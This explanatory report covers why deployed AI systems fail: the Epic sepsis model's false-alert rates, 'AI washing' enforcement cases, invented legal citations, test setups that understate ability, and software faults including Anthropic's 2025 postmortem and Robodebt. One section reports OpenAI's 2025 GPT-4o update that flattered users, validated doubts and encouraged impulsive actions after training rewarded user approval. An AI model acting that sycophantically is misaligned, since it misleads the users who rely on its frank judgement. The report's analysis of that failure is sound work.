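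Medical studies often compare AI with a weak human standard too. Raji and colleagues cite a review of 81 non-randomised studies that compared AI with clinicians at reading medical images. The median study used only four experts. With a group that small, one poor performer can make the AI look much better than the profession as a whole.

A system's results also depend on its settings. Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, reports a match when its confidence exceeds a threshold. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the default threshold to compare members of the US Congress with a database of police photographs, and the service falsely matched 28 members. Amazon replied that police should use a threshold of 95 or 99 percent, but some customers did not. Amazon's promotional material had used 80 or 85 percent, the advice to go higher was hard to find in the manuals,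 and at least one police customer said it had not known about the advice.

### Why most sepsis alerts are false

When a system looks for something rare, it can perform well on standard measures and most of its alarms can still be false. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model in 2018 that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's patients. At the cutoff they studied, the model flagged 33 percent of the patients who developed sepsis (its sensitivity) and left alone 83 percent of those who did not (its specificity).

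About 70 of every 1,000 hospital stays involved sepsis, and the model flagged 23 of them. It also flagged 158 of the other 930, or 17 percent. Only 23 of its 181 alerts, about one in eight, were correct. If half of all stays involved sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 165 correct alerts and 85 false ones, so about two in three would be correct. A vendor who quotes only sensitivity and specificity therefore doesn't tell hospitals how often the alerts will be false.

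Results from other outside tests of version 1 varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests. The AUC, a common measure for such models, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss gives 0.5, so the lowest result was slightly worse than chance.

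Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the first version's poor results, including its use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model was partly detecting their suspicion. This form of leakage makes a model look better in testing but doesn't alert doctors to anything they don't already suspect.

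Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems. At each system, they set the cutoff to flag 60 percent of sepsis cases. Between 13 and 26 percent of version 2's alerts were correct, compared with 7 to 14 percent of version 1's at the same sensitivity. The next table shows what two of their results mean for 1,000 visits.

| Per 1,000 stays or visits | Version 1, Michigan, 2021 study | Version 2, Michigan | Version 2, Oregon |
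|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 41 | 64 |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 60% | 60% |
| Specificity | 83% | 83% | 88% |
| Correct alerts | 23 | 25 | 38 |
| False alerts | 158 | 163 | 112 |
| Alerts that are right | about 1 in 8 | about 1 in 8 | about 1 in 4 |

The share of correct alerts is the same in both Michigan columns, although version 2 caught nearly twice the proportion of cases. Sepsis was rarer in the newer sample, which offset the improvement. If sepsis had been as common as in the older sample, at 7 percent, about one in five of version 2's alerts would have been correct.

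The 60 percent figure leaves out some sepsis cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who had already met the criteria for sepsis by then. At Michigan this removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42 percent. The cutoff needed to reach 60 percent sensitivity was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's cutoff could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

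The new version can still be useful. In the cases it caught, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first showed signs of recognising sepsis, depending on the health system. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 percent increase in mortality. One early treatment may justify seven unnecessary checks, as long as staff don't start ignoring the alerts. According to Epic figures cited by Wong and colleagues, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

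### Advertising claims and "AI washing"

Regulators and lawyers call it "AI washing" when a company exaggerates what its AI does or how much AI it uses. The best-known US consumer case concerns DoNotPay, an online service that advertised itself as the "world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, said the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its legal features.

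The FTC's complaint accused DoNotPay of making some claims without evidence and others that were false or misleading. In letters to people who commented on the case, the FTC described the comparison with a human lawyer as unsubstantiated, meaning that DoNotPay lacked evidence for it. The agency did not have to show how badly the service performed. It called two other claims false or misleading. One was that a general subscription included features that it did not. The other was that the service could check a small business's website for breaches of state and federal law using only the customer's email address. At best, the address leads to the website, and much of what the law regulates, such as how a firm stores customer data, isn't visible there. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that the company settled without admitting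 or denying the allegations.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, brought its first cases of this kind in March 2024, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Both agencies continued to bring such cases in 2025.

| Company | Agency and year | What the company claimed | What the agency said was true | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | SEC, 2024 | AI used clients' own data to choose investments | The company had not used the data that way | $225,000 penalty |
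| Global Predictions | SEC, 2024 | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation | SEC, 2025 | Its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | People had to step in for most orders | No fine |
| DoNotPay | FTC, 2025 | Its service performed like a human lawyer | The company had no evidence for this | $193,000, notices to past subscribers, limits on advertising |
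| accessiBe | FTC, 2025 | Its tool could make any website meet accessibility guidelines | The tool did not do so | $1 million |
| Workado | FTC, 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98 percent accurate | It scored 53 percent on general text | No payment, but it must have evidence for future claims |

Workado's case involved both a false advertisement and a mismatch between training and use. According to the FTC, the company sold its detector for text of all kinds but developed the model to classify academic writing. On general text, the detector did little better than a coin toss. Presto's case resembles that of ScaleFactor, a start-up whose accountants did by hand the work its software supposedly did. In such cases the customer may get a usable service, but people who pay for automation, or invest in it, are misled about its costs and how far it can grow.

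The penalties are small for companies that raise millions from investors. The requirement to have evidence probably matters more, because it moves the cost of testing from the customer to the seller. But agencies examine only a few products, so a clean record with them does not mean that anyone has checked a company's claims.

### Trust in fluent text

People can overestimate a system even when the seller has promised nothing. A language model writes by predicting what is likely to come next, so when it invents a court case, it includes plausible parties, a court, a volume and a page number. Readers usually take such details as a sign that someone has looked the case up. In 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

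Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The total rose from 712 in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). People who are supposed to catch such errors have also made them. In a 2026 decision listed in the database, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

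The total keeps rising, but the number of new cases may be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the apparent drop mainly to better models, but part of it could be due to delays in finding cases. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, over 200 more than the database held in late December 2025. Charlotin evidently finds many decisions months after courts issue them, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

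The count also doesn't show how often lawyers file invented citations. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) presents a study of millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025. Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park found no spike in invalid citations after generative AI spread. Roughly 6 percent of citations were defective in every year, including those before ChatGPT. They warn that AI inventions are very hard to distinguish from human slips at this scale, so ordinary typing errors could hide a modest increase. Even so, their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that invented cases have flooded the courts. Charlotin also thinks there are not that many, all things considered.

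The cases are still good evidence of over-trust, because someone who files an invented case has usually skipped a check that takes minutes. The nonprofit Free Law Project has a free tool that finds the case behind a citation, and AI can also do the checking. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test in which a GPT-5 agent, able to search legal databases and the web, caught every non-existent citation and 84 percent of the citations that misrepresented what a real case said.

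Specialist tools do not remove the need for a lawyer to check the work. Charlotin lists court decisions from 2026 on invented cases in which lawyers had used products from LexisNexis, a legal research company. As inventions become rarer, the remaining errors may be harder to spot. Hicks cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to concede, or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. A citation checker does not flag a real case, so only a lawyer who reads the case and knows the client will notice these errors.

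Officials can also over-trust a numerical result. After the BBC exposed cheating in English tests for UK visas in 2014, the testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the exam for someone else. Raji and colleagues report that it classified 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 percent as questionable. Flagging 97 percent of tests should have raised doubts about the system, but the Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, began cancelling visas. It could not judge the results itself and did not at first ask an outside expert. Experts later put the error rate at 1 to 30 percent. If those rates apply to the roughly 34,000 invalid results, between about 340 and 10,000 people were wrongly accused.

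### Does deployed AI still often fail?

Raji and colleagues opened their 2022 paper with the sentence "Deployed AI systems often do not work." Their cases showed many ways a product can fail, but they selected those cases because the technology had failed, so the cases cannot show what share of all products work. The claim was plausible in 2022, but the evidence for "often" was always weaker than the evidence that such failures happened and hurt people.

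Systems have improved a great deal since. One of the strongest recent results comes from MAI-DxO, a Microsoft diagnostic system that coordinates AI models to imitate a panel of doctors. Microsoft tested it on a benchmark of simulated patients. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early report on the project, explains that a doctor or an AI works through each case by asking questions and ordering tests, each with a price, before making a diagnosis. This is closer to medical practice than an exam question that supplies all the relevant facts at once.

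In October 2026 the journal *Science* published the newer results. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and a cheaper version 81 percent. Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

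These gaps are too large to dismiss, but simulated cases leave open how the system would compare with doctors in practice. Microsoft compared it with individual physicians, although a hospital would normally send such puzzling patients to specialists, who often work as a team. A simulated patient also answers from a written record. Real patients forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and sometimes lie, and part of a doctor's skill is noticing when they do.

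The mix of cases matters here, as in the sepsis example. Medical journals publish cases that turned out to have an interesting diagnosis. Many people who visit a doctor have nothing serious, and a system that excels at finding rare diseases might order too many tests for them. The emergency cases come closer to ordinary practice, but neither set shows whether patients would recover faster or live longer. Microsoft titled its announcement of the results *Building Medical Superintelligence*, but it will need evidence from hospitals to show that it has achieved that goal. It plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system while physicians assess them independently.

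Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a separate study in which an OpenAI model, given real patients' profiles and histories, reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 percent of emergency cases, compared with 55 percent for physicians. This lead is much smaller than in Microsoft's simulations. The harder conditions could explain the difference, but the study also used a different model and different doctors, so comparing the two results does not show how much performance a system loses outside a simulation.

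The 2022 verdict is out of date as a general statement about AI. The best current systems outperform physicians on difficult diagnostic tests and can find errors in legal briefs that their authors missed. The verdict holds up better as a warning about particular products, because the system an organisation has installed may be far behind the best available. According to Epic's figures, more than 100 organisations had still not switched to its better sepsis model almost three years after its release.

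### When people expect too little

Underestimating AI also causes harm. A hospital may turn down a tool that would have saved lives, and a government or company may prepare for weaker systems than the ones it will face, including those used by criminals. Testing errors can lead to underestimates as well as exaggerated claims, because a test can be harder or easier than real use, and a score can be out of date.

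One common mistake is to test a model without the tools it would have in practice. In an experiment that Princeton CITP describes, GPT-5 caught 82.8 percent of faulty citations when it could search repeatedly before deciding, and nearly 20 percentage points fewer when it couldn't. Medical results depend on the setup too. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* reports that Microsoft's coordinating software raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points. Someone who tested those models by typing the cases into a plain chatbot could easily have mistaken the results for the limit of what the models could do.

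Old results become more misleading as AI progress speeds up. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched that tier in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 percent of it. Within a year, the top scores were several times as high, and anyone who had planned around the first figure would have badly underestimated what AI could do on these problems. The jump does not mean that AI improved as much at everything else, and a high score in mathematics is weak evidence of how well a model handles a confused patient.

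An organisation that tests a system only when it buys it will miss such changes. Suppose a hospital had tested Epic's first sepsis model in 2021, found that seven in eight alerts were false, and decided that AI could not predict sepsis. It might have been right to reject that model. But if it never tested the second version, it would miss a model that gives fewer false alarms for every case it catches, and some of its patients would be treated hours later than they could have been.

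## Software errors: faults in code, configuration, data and objectives

An AI system that is capable of doing its job can still fail because someone made a mistake in building or running it. A software error is a fault in the system's code, configuration, data handling or stated objective. Many of these faults would break any computer program, but some are harder to notice in an AI system.

| Kind of fault | Example | How people usually find it |
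|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug in the code around a model | A script reads a blank end date as zero months of service | Tests with known answers, code review, crash reports |
| Wrong setting or faulty connection between systems | An engineer starts far fewer copies of a model than users need | Comparing live settings with the intended ones, alarms for slow or failed requests |
| Fault in data handling | A program treats a yearly total as if the person earned it evenly | Following single records from their source to the final result |
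| Objective that rewards the wrong thing | Training favours replies that users like, including flattery | Measuring something the objective leaves out, reading the output |
| Bug in code that AI wrote | A coding assistant leaves out a check on who may open a file | The same methods as for other bugs, though there is more code to check |

The last kind does damage in the same way as an ordinary bug, but AI wrote the code. It has its own row because AI can write code faster than people can read it. Configuration faults also range widely, from one that slows a website to one that gives an agent in a test environment access to real systems, which can lead to accidents.

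### Why a model's mistake is not a bug

Suppose a post office uses a model to read five-digit postcodes, and it misreads one in 100, mostly because some people's 7s look like 1s. These errors remained after training adjusted the model's internal numbers, of which there may be billions, to fit the examples as well as possible. No line of the program is wrong. Now suppose a programmer also wrote code that swaps the last two digits when saving the result. This bug changes every postcode whose last two digits differ, about 90 percent of them if the digits are random, and correcting one line fixes it.

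The engineers can't fix the misread 7s in the same way. They can train the model on more 7s, but this changes internal numbers that also affect how it reads other digits, so it may start to misread some 1s that it used to get right. Unlike a bug fix, which either works or doesn't, retraining usually changes how often the model makes errors. The engineers can tell whether the new model is better only by counting its errors on a large sample.

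Mistakes by language models are also hard to reproduce because these models normally pick each word at random from the likely ones. If a prompt leads to a bad answer once in 100 attempts, an engineer who tries it 20 times has an 82 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The engineer would need about 300 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once. Developers can set a model to always pick the most likely word, but the answer may still vary with the hardware and the other requests the server is processing.

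People outside the company have even less evidence of the cause, because a bug and a statistical mistake can produce the same bad answer. The GMF taxonomy of incident causes allows for this uncertainty. Sidhu and colleagues explain that whoever classifies an incident marks each technical cause as either "known" or "potential".

### What goes wrong in cloud AI services

Microsoft hosts AI models for other companies. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in these services between June 2020 and February 2024 with incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. Engineers or customers reported 38.3 percent of the AI incidents, and automated monitors caught the rest. In the other services, engineers or customers reported only 13.7 percent.

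Part of the gap probably arose because the AI services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. But generative AI also has failures that an ordinary monitor cannot detect. One monitor at Microsoft raised an alarm when more than 4 percent of requests in an hour failed. If a model returns nonsense promptly without an error message, that monitor counts the request as a success. Such invalid output was the main symptom in 14.5 percent of the serious AI incidents, and users often had to report it.

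Making the monitors more sensitive would give engineers more false alarms to investigate. False alarms already made up 11.0 percent of the incidents that monitors reported in AI services, compared with 3.8 percent in other services.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the serious incidents by cause:

| Main cause | Share of serious incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | A worn-out chip makes a model produce gibberish |
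| Configuration | 24.5% | Two components use incompatible settings |
| Code bugs | 21.5% | A program accepts a badly formatted training file |
| Customers' use of the service | 14.1% | A badly built query overloads a server |
| Operators' errors | 12.7% | Staff use an expired password or key |

A bug in the code was the main cause of only about a fifth of these incidents, and engineers ended just 7.6 percent of them by changing code. Writing and testing a fix takes time, so they often first restored an earlier version or used a temporary workaround. Even so, AI incidents took an average of 72 percent longer to bring under control than other incidents.

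The study does not show how often AI services fail, because Microsoft withheld the incident counts. It also covers only one company, and its data ends in early 2024, so today's monitors may catch more. Sidhu and colleagues still cite the 38.3 percent figure as evidence of gaps in automated monitoring. They add that providers may be unable to detect harms spread thinly over many people, and may depend on those people to report them.

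### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, began to complain that its answers had got worse. The company eventually found three separate faults in the systems that run the models and described them in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| What went wrong | Models affected | When | How Anthropic ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed on 4 September, later on some platforms | Corrected the routing |
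| A wrong setting on one type of chip gave high probability to words that should almost never appear | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Reversed the change |
| New code triggered a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August; reversed for Haiku on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September | Reversed the change, then replaced the faulty method |

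The routing error at first affected 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. An error in a small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each person sends many requests. If every message has a 0.8 percent chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 50 has a 33 percent chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice the errors were less evenly spread across users, since follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

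The second fault was easier to recognise. Some people who asked questions in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

The compiler fault had a longer history. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most likely word sometimes disappeared, and added a workaround. The chips calculated some probabilities in a 16-bit number format, which keeps only two or three significant digits, and others in a more precise 32-bit format, so two steps could give the same word different probabilities. In a simplified example, one step might give the most likely word a probability of 0.4012 and another 0.4004. If the program then keeps only words that reach 0.4012, it throws out the most likely word.

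In August 2025 its engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely words. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The results also depended on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, as with a model's statistical mistakes, although the cause was an ordinary bug.

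Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. The first complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not at first connect the increase with that day's server change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

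Standard tests would struggle to detect such a fault. Suppose a test has 500 questions and a model without the fault answers 80 percent correctly. Chance can move the score by up to about 3.5 percentage points either way. If the fault affects 0.8 percent of requests and halves accuracy on those, the average score falls by 0.3 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. If it affects 16 percent of requests, the score falls by 6.4 points, but only if the test requests pass through the same faulty routing as customers' requests.

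Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the live system, as well as on models before deployment. It also developed tests that better distinguish working from broken versions, added a check for unexpected characters, and switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method of finding the most likely words. Its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared.

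The postmortem is unusually detailed, and in it Anthropic admitted embarrassing errors. This makes it good evidence that the three faults occurred, but weaker evidence that nothing else was wrong. For example, customers cannot check Anthropic's claim that it never lowered quality to cope with high demand.

### Robodebt: a yearly income divided by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler technology and did far more damage. People on income support must report their earnings each fortnight, because those earnings affect their benefit for that fortnight. The tax office's records show what employers say they paid each person over a longer period, often a full year. From 2015, the Department of Human Services used a program to compare the two and ask people to explain any difference online. If someone didn't answer or couldn't account for the difference, the program divided the employer's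 figure evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's fortnightly income.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefits for the next 13, correctly reporting no income. The employer has declared A$26,000 for the year. Averaging this over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person seems to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits.

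Under simplified rules, for example, the benefit might be A$600 a fortnight and fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. Someone who earns A$1,000 a fortnight would lose A$400 of the benefit. The program would calculate an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total. The scheme could also add a 10 percent penalty, bringing the bill to A$5,720 for a person who owes nothing.

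The calculation is correct for anyone who earns the same amount all year. It would also have worked in this example if the employer had recorded that the job ended halfway through, since A$26,000 over 13 fortnights is A$2,000 each. It fails for people with irregular work. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the public inquiry into the scheme, singles out students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Averaging can also hide a real debt. Someone who earns A$2,000 in one fortnight, conceals it and earns nothing else that year appears to have earned A$77 a fortnight, too little to affect the benefit in the example.

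The inquiry was the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* shows the scale of the scheme. The government planned to apply the process to 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, or about 289,000 a year, and later extended it to more years. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 such files for each year. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Bill Shorten, a minister in a later government, put the total at A$1.76 billion in alleged debts against some 526,000 people, about A$3,350 each, in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*.

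Robodebt automated its calculations without machine learning. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission described a "system of business rules" that could take only predefined actions. Robodebt would probably fall outside the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, which requires a system to infer how to produce its output. It still belongs with the failures of AI systems because a program that uses a trained model to score people can mishandle a yearly total in the same way, and the people accused as a result may find the error harder to explain.

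The department had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that it reflected their real income. Staff had also contacted employers and examined files. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the result themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's finding that removing people from the process was "a key factor in the harm it did".

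This fault was easy to find, unlike Anthropic's compiler fault. A pilot had already suggested that 60 percent of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably wrong. In January 2017 a worker told a journalist of further errors, such as counting the same income twice when the program failed to recognise an employer. The worker also said staff were not allowed to check the results against evidence people had provided. Managers instead told the minister about the record number of reviews and the money saved. Officials hid legal advice from the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government.

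The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme continued despite heavy public criticism until November 2019, when the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. A class action and the cancellation of the debts followed in 2020. Some of the people the scheme pursued had died by suicide. The Commission recommended that when the government automates decisions, it should publish the rules in a form that independent experts can examine, and that a public body should have the power to audit them. Checking the program's arithmetic would not have prevented the harm, because the program did the calculation that officials had asked for. The error was in treating averaged income as proof of a debt, which the Commission found it was not.

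### An objective that rewarded flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to how the company trained the update.

In this stage of training, the model writes several replies, software scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal usually helps, because a thumbs-down often means something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them.

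An invented example shows how the weighting can change what a model learns. A frank reply to a bad business plan scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 5 for quality and 9 for approval. If quality counts for 80 percent of the total, the frank reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 5.8. If the two count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.0 to 6.5. The flattering reply leads whenever approval counts for more than about 43 percent, even though every score is accurate and the code has no errors.

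OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes that had each looked good separately, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated each change. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In both explanations, the fault was in what the training rewarded. The health care algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness had a similar fault.

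Some expert testers told OpenAI before the launch that the model felt slightly off. But the model did well on its standard tests, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI went ahead. None of the tests required for a launch measured flattery. The user trial was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward signal, it relied largely on what people liked in the moment. A test can expose a bad objective only if it measures something other than what the objective rewards, such as whether the model still points out flaws in a plan when the user is proud of it.

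OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it had concluded from feedback and internal monitoring that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the update for four or five days, compared with several weeks for Anthropic's routing error. The flattery was easier to recognise than an intermittent fault because it appeared across many conversations and people could describe it and share examples.

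OpenAI promised to add tests for this kind of flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch even when the metrics are good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, let some users try new versions early, and announce even small updates. These changes to its decision-making matter because the company already had evidence of the fault in testers' comments in April, but no rule required the company to take them into account.

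### Bugs in code that AI wrote

Bugs in AI-written code are mostly familiar ones, such as a missing input check or an unhandled case. But the person who asked for the code may never have read it closely. If the same model also writes the tests, they may contain the same error as the code, in which case the incorrect code will pass.

The best-known measurements of faults in AI-written code concern security. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and other researchers at New York University tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, in 89 programming situations where security mistakes were likely. About 40 percent of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 tasks and found security flaws in 45 percent of the results. The tasks differed, so the higher figure does not show that AI code became less secure. Both figures are also poor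 guides to ordinary code, because both sets of tasks were chosen to make mistakes likely. Neither test had programmers do the same work for comparison.

Both results are also old for this field. Current coding agents can run their programs, read the error messages and try again, which the earlier assistants did not do. It would be wrong to apply the 45 percent rate to current agents or to assume that the flaws are gone. A better test would give current agents and experienced programmers the same everyday tasks and count the defects that remain after normal review.

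A lower defect rate can still produce more defects if a team writes more code. A team that writes 10,000 lines a month with five defects per 1,000 lines introduces 50 defects. If AI helps it write 50,000 lines a month with three defects per 1,000, it introduces 150, and reviewers have five times as much code to read.

AI can also help find software errors. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked the model Opus 5.5 to translate one of the company's software kits into a formal mathematical language. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of proposed corrections, some for bugs that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order. This shows that software from a leading AI company still contained bugs worth fixing, but not whether people or AI had written them or how many others the model missed.

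### What machine-checked proofs cover

A test runs a program on particular inputs, so it can miss a fault that appears only on others. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Formal verification instead proves a statement about all inputs at once. For example, reading item number *i* from a list of *n* items is safe if *i* is at least 0 and less than *n*. A proof can show that this condition holds whenever the program reaches that instruction. A small program called a proof checker then confirms each step of the proof.

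Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a made-up step in an AI's proof does no harm, because the proof checker rejects it and the AI has to try again. He would therefore rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would prefer such code to handwritten code. The old objection was that proofs took too much work, as when verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

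*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic, working with the formal verification company Theorem, had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. In some cases Claude first had to correct bugs, including ones that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it unusual inputs to make it crash. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the volume of proof at a billion lines rather than 180 million. Either amount is far more than people could read, so the software that checks the proofs is important.

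EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 test programs, each of which calls part of a library. The proofs show that these programs finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Library code that the test programs never reach may still contain bugs.

The proofs also assume a particular computer, a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. The security company Zellic and the start-up V12 have begun to extend this kind of proof to x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. Both projects verified compiled code, the instructions that the processor carries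 out, rather than the source code. A compiler fault like the one that affected Claude therefore cannot introduce an error after the proof. A worn-out chip could still cause one, because the mathematical model does not include wear.

A larger limit is the specification, the statement of what the program should do. A tax calculator that always answers zero never crashes, so it would pass a proof of the kind Anthropic published. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. Robodebt is an extreme case. If its specification had required the program to divide the employer's total evenly among the fortnights, a flawless proof would have confirmed that it did so without preventing any of the false debts.

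Keles is optimistic about formal verification but warns that verified systems can still have bugs, and that people mean very different things by "verified". A buyer can reasonably ask which property the seller proved, for which parts of the program and under what assumptions. A chatbot's seller could verify the code that sends each request to the right server, but could not yet prove that the replies are honest or free of flattery, because nobody has written a precise specification of either.

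## Accidents: how an unintended act reaches people and outside systems

A fault in an AI system leads to an accident only when other things also go wrong. In the best-documented accidents, the system had a fault, it was in a situation that nobody had tested, a safeguard or supervisor failed to stop it, and it could harm something of value.

Suppose a hospital uses a robot to carry medicines between wards, and the robot's camera cannot detect glass. This causes no problems for a year because every door on the route is wooden, but then builders install a glass one. The robot has a bumper meant to stop it on contact, but a technician has made it less sensitive because curtains kept triggering it. The robot drives into the glass door. Most of the time this would only crack the glass, but a patient is standing behind the door and could be hurt.

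Removing any one of the four conditions would have prevented the injury, so an investigator could truthfully blame the camera, the new door, the technician or the decision to run the robot where patients walk. In many arguments about the causes of AI accidents, each side similarly names something that was necessary for the harm. It is more useful to ask which of those conditions will still be present next time.

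### How small risks add up

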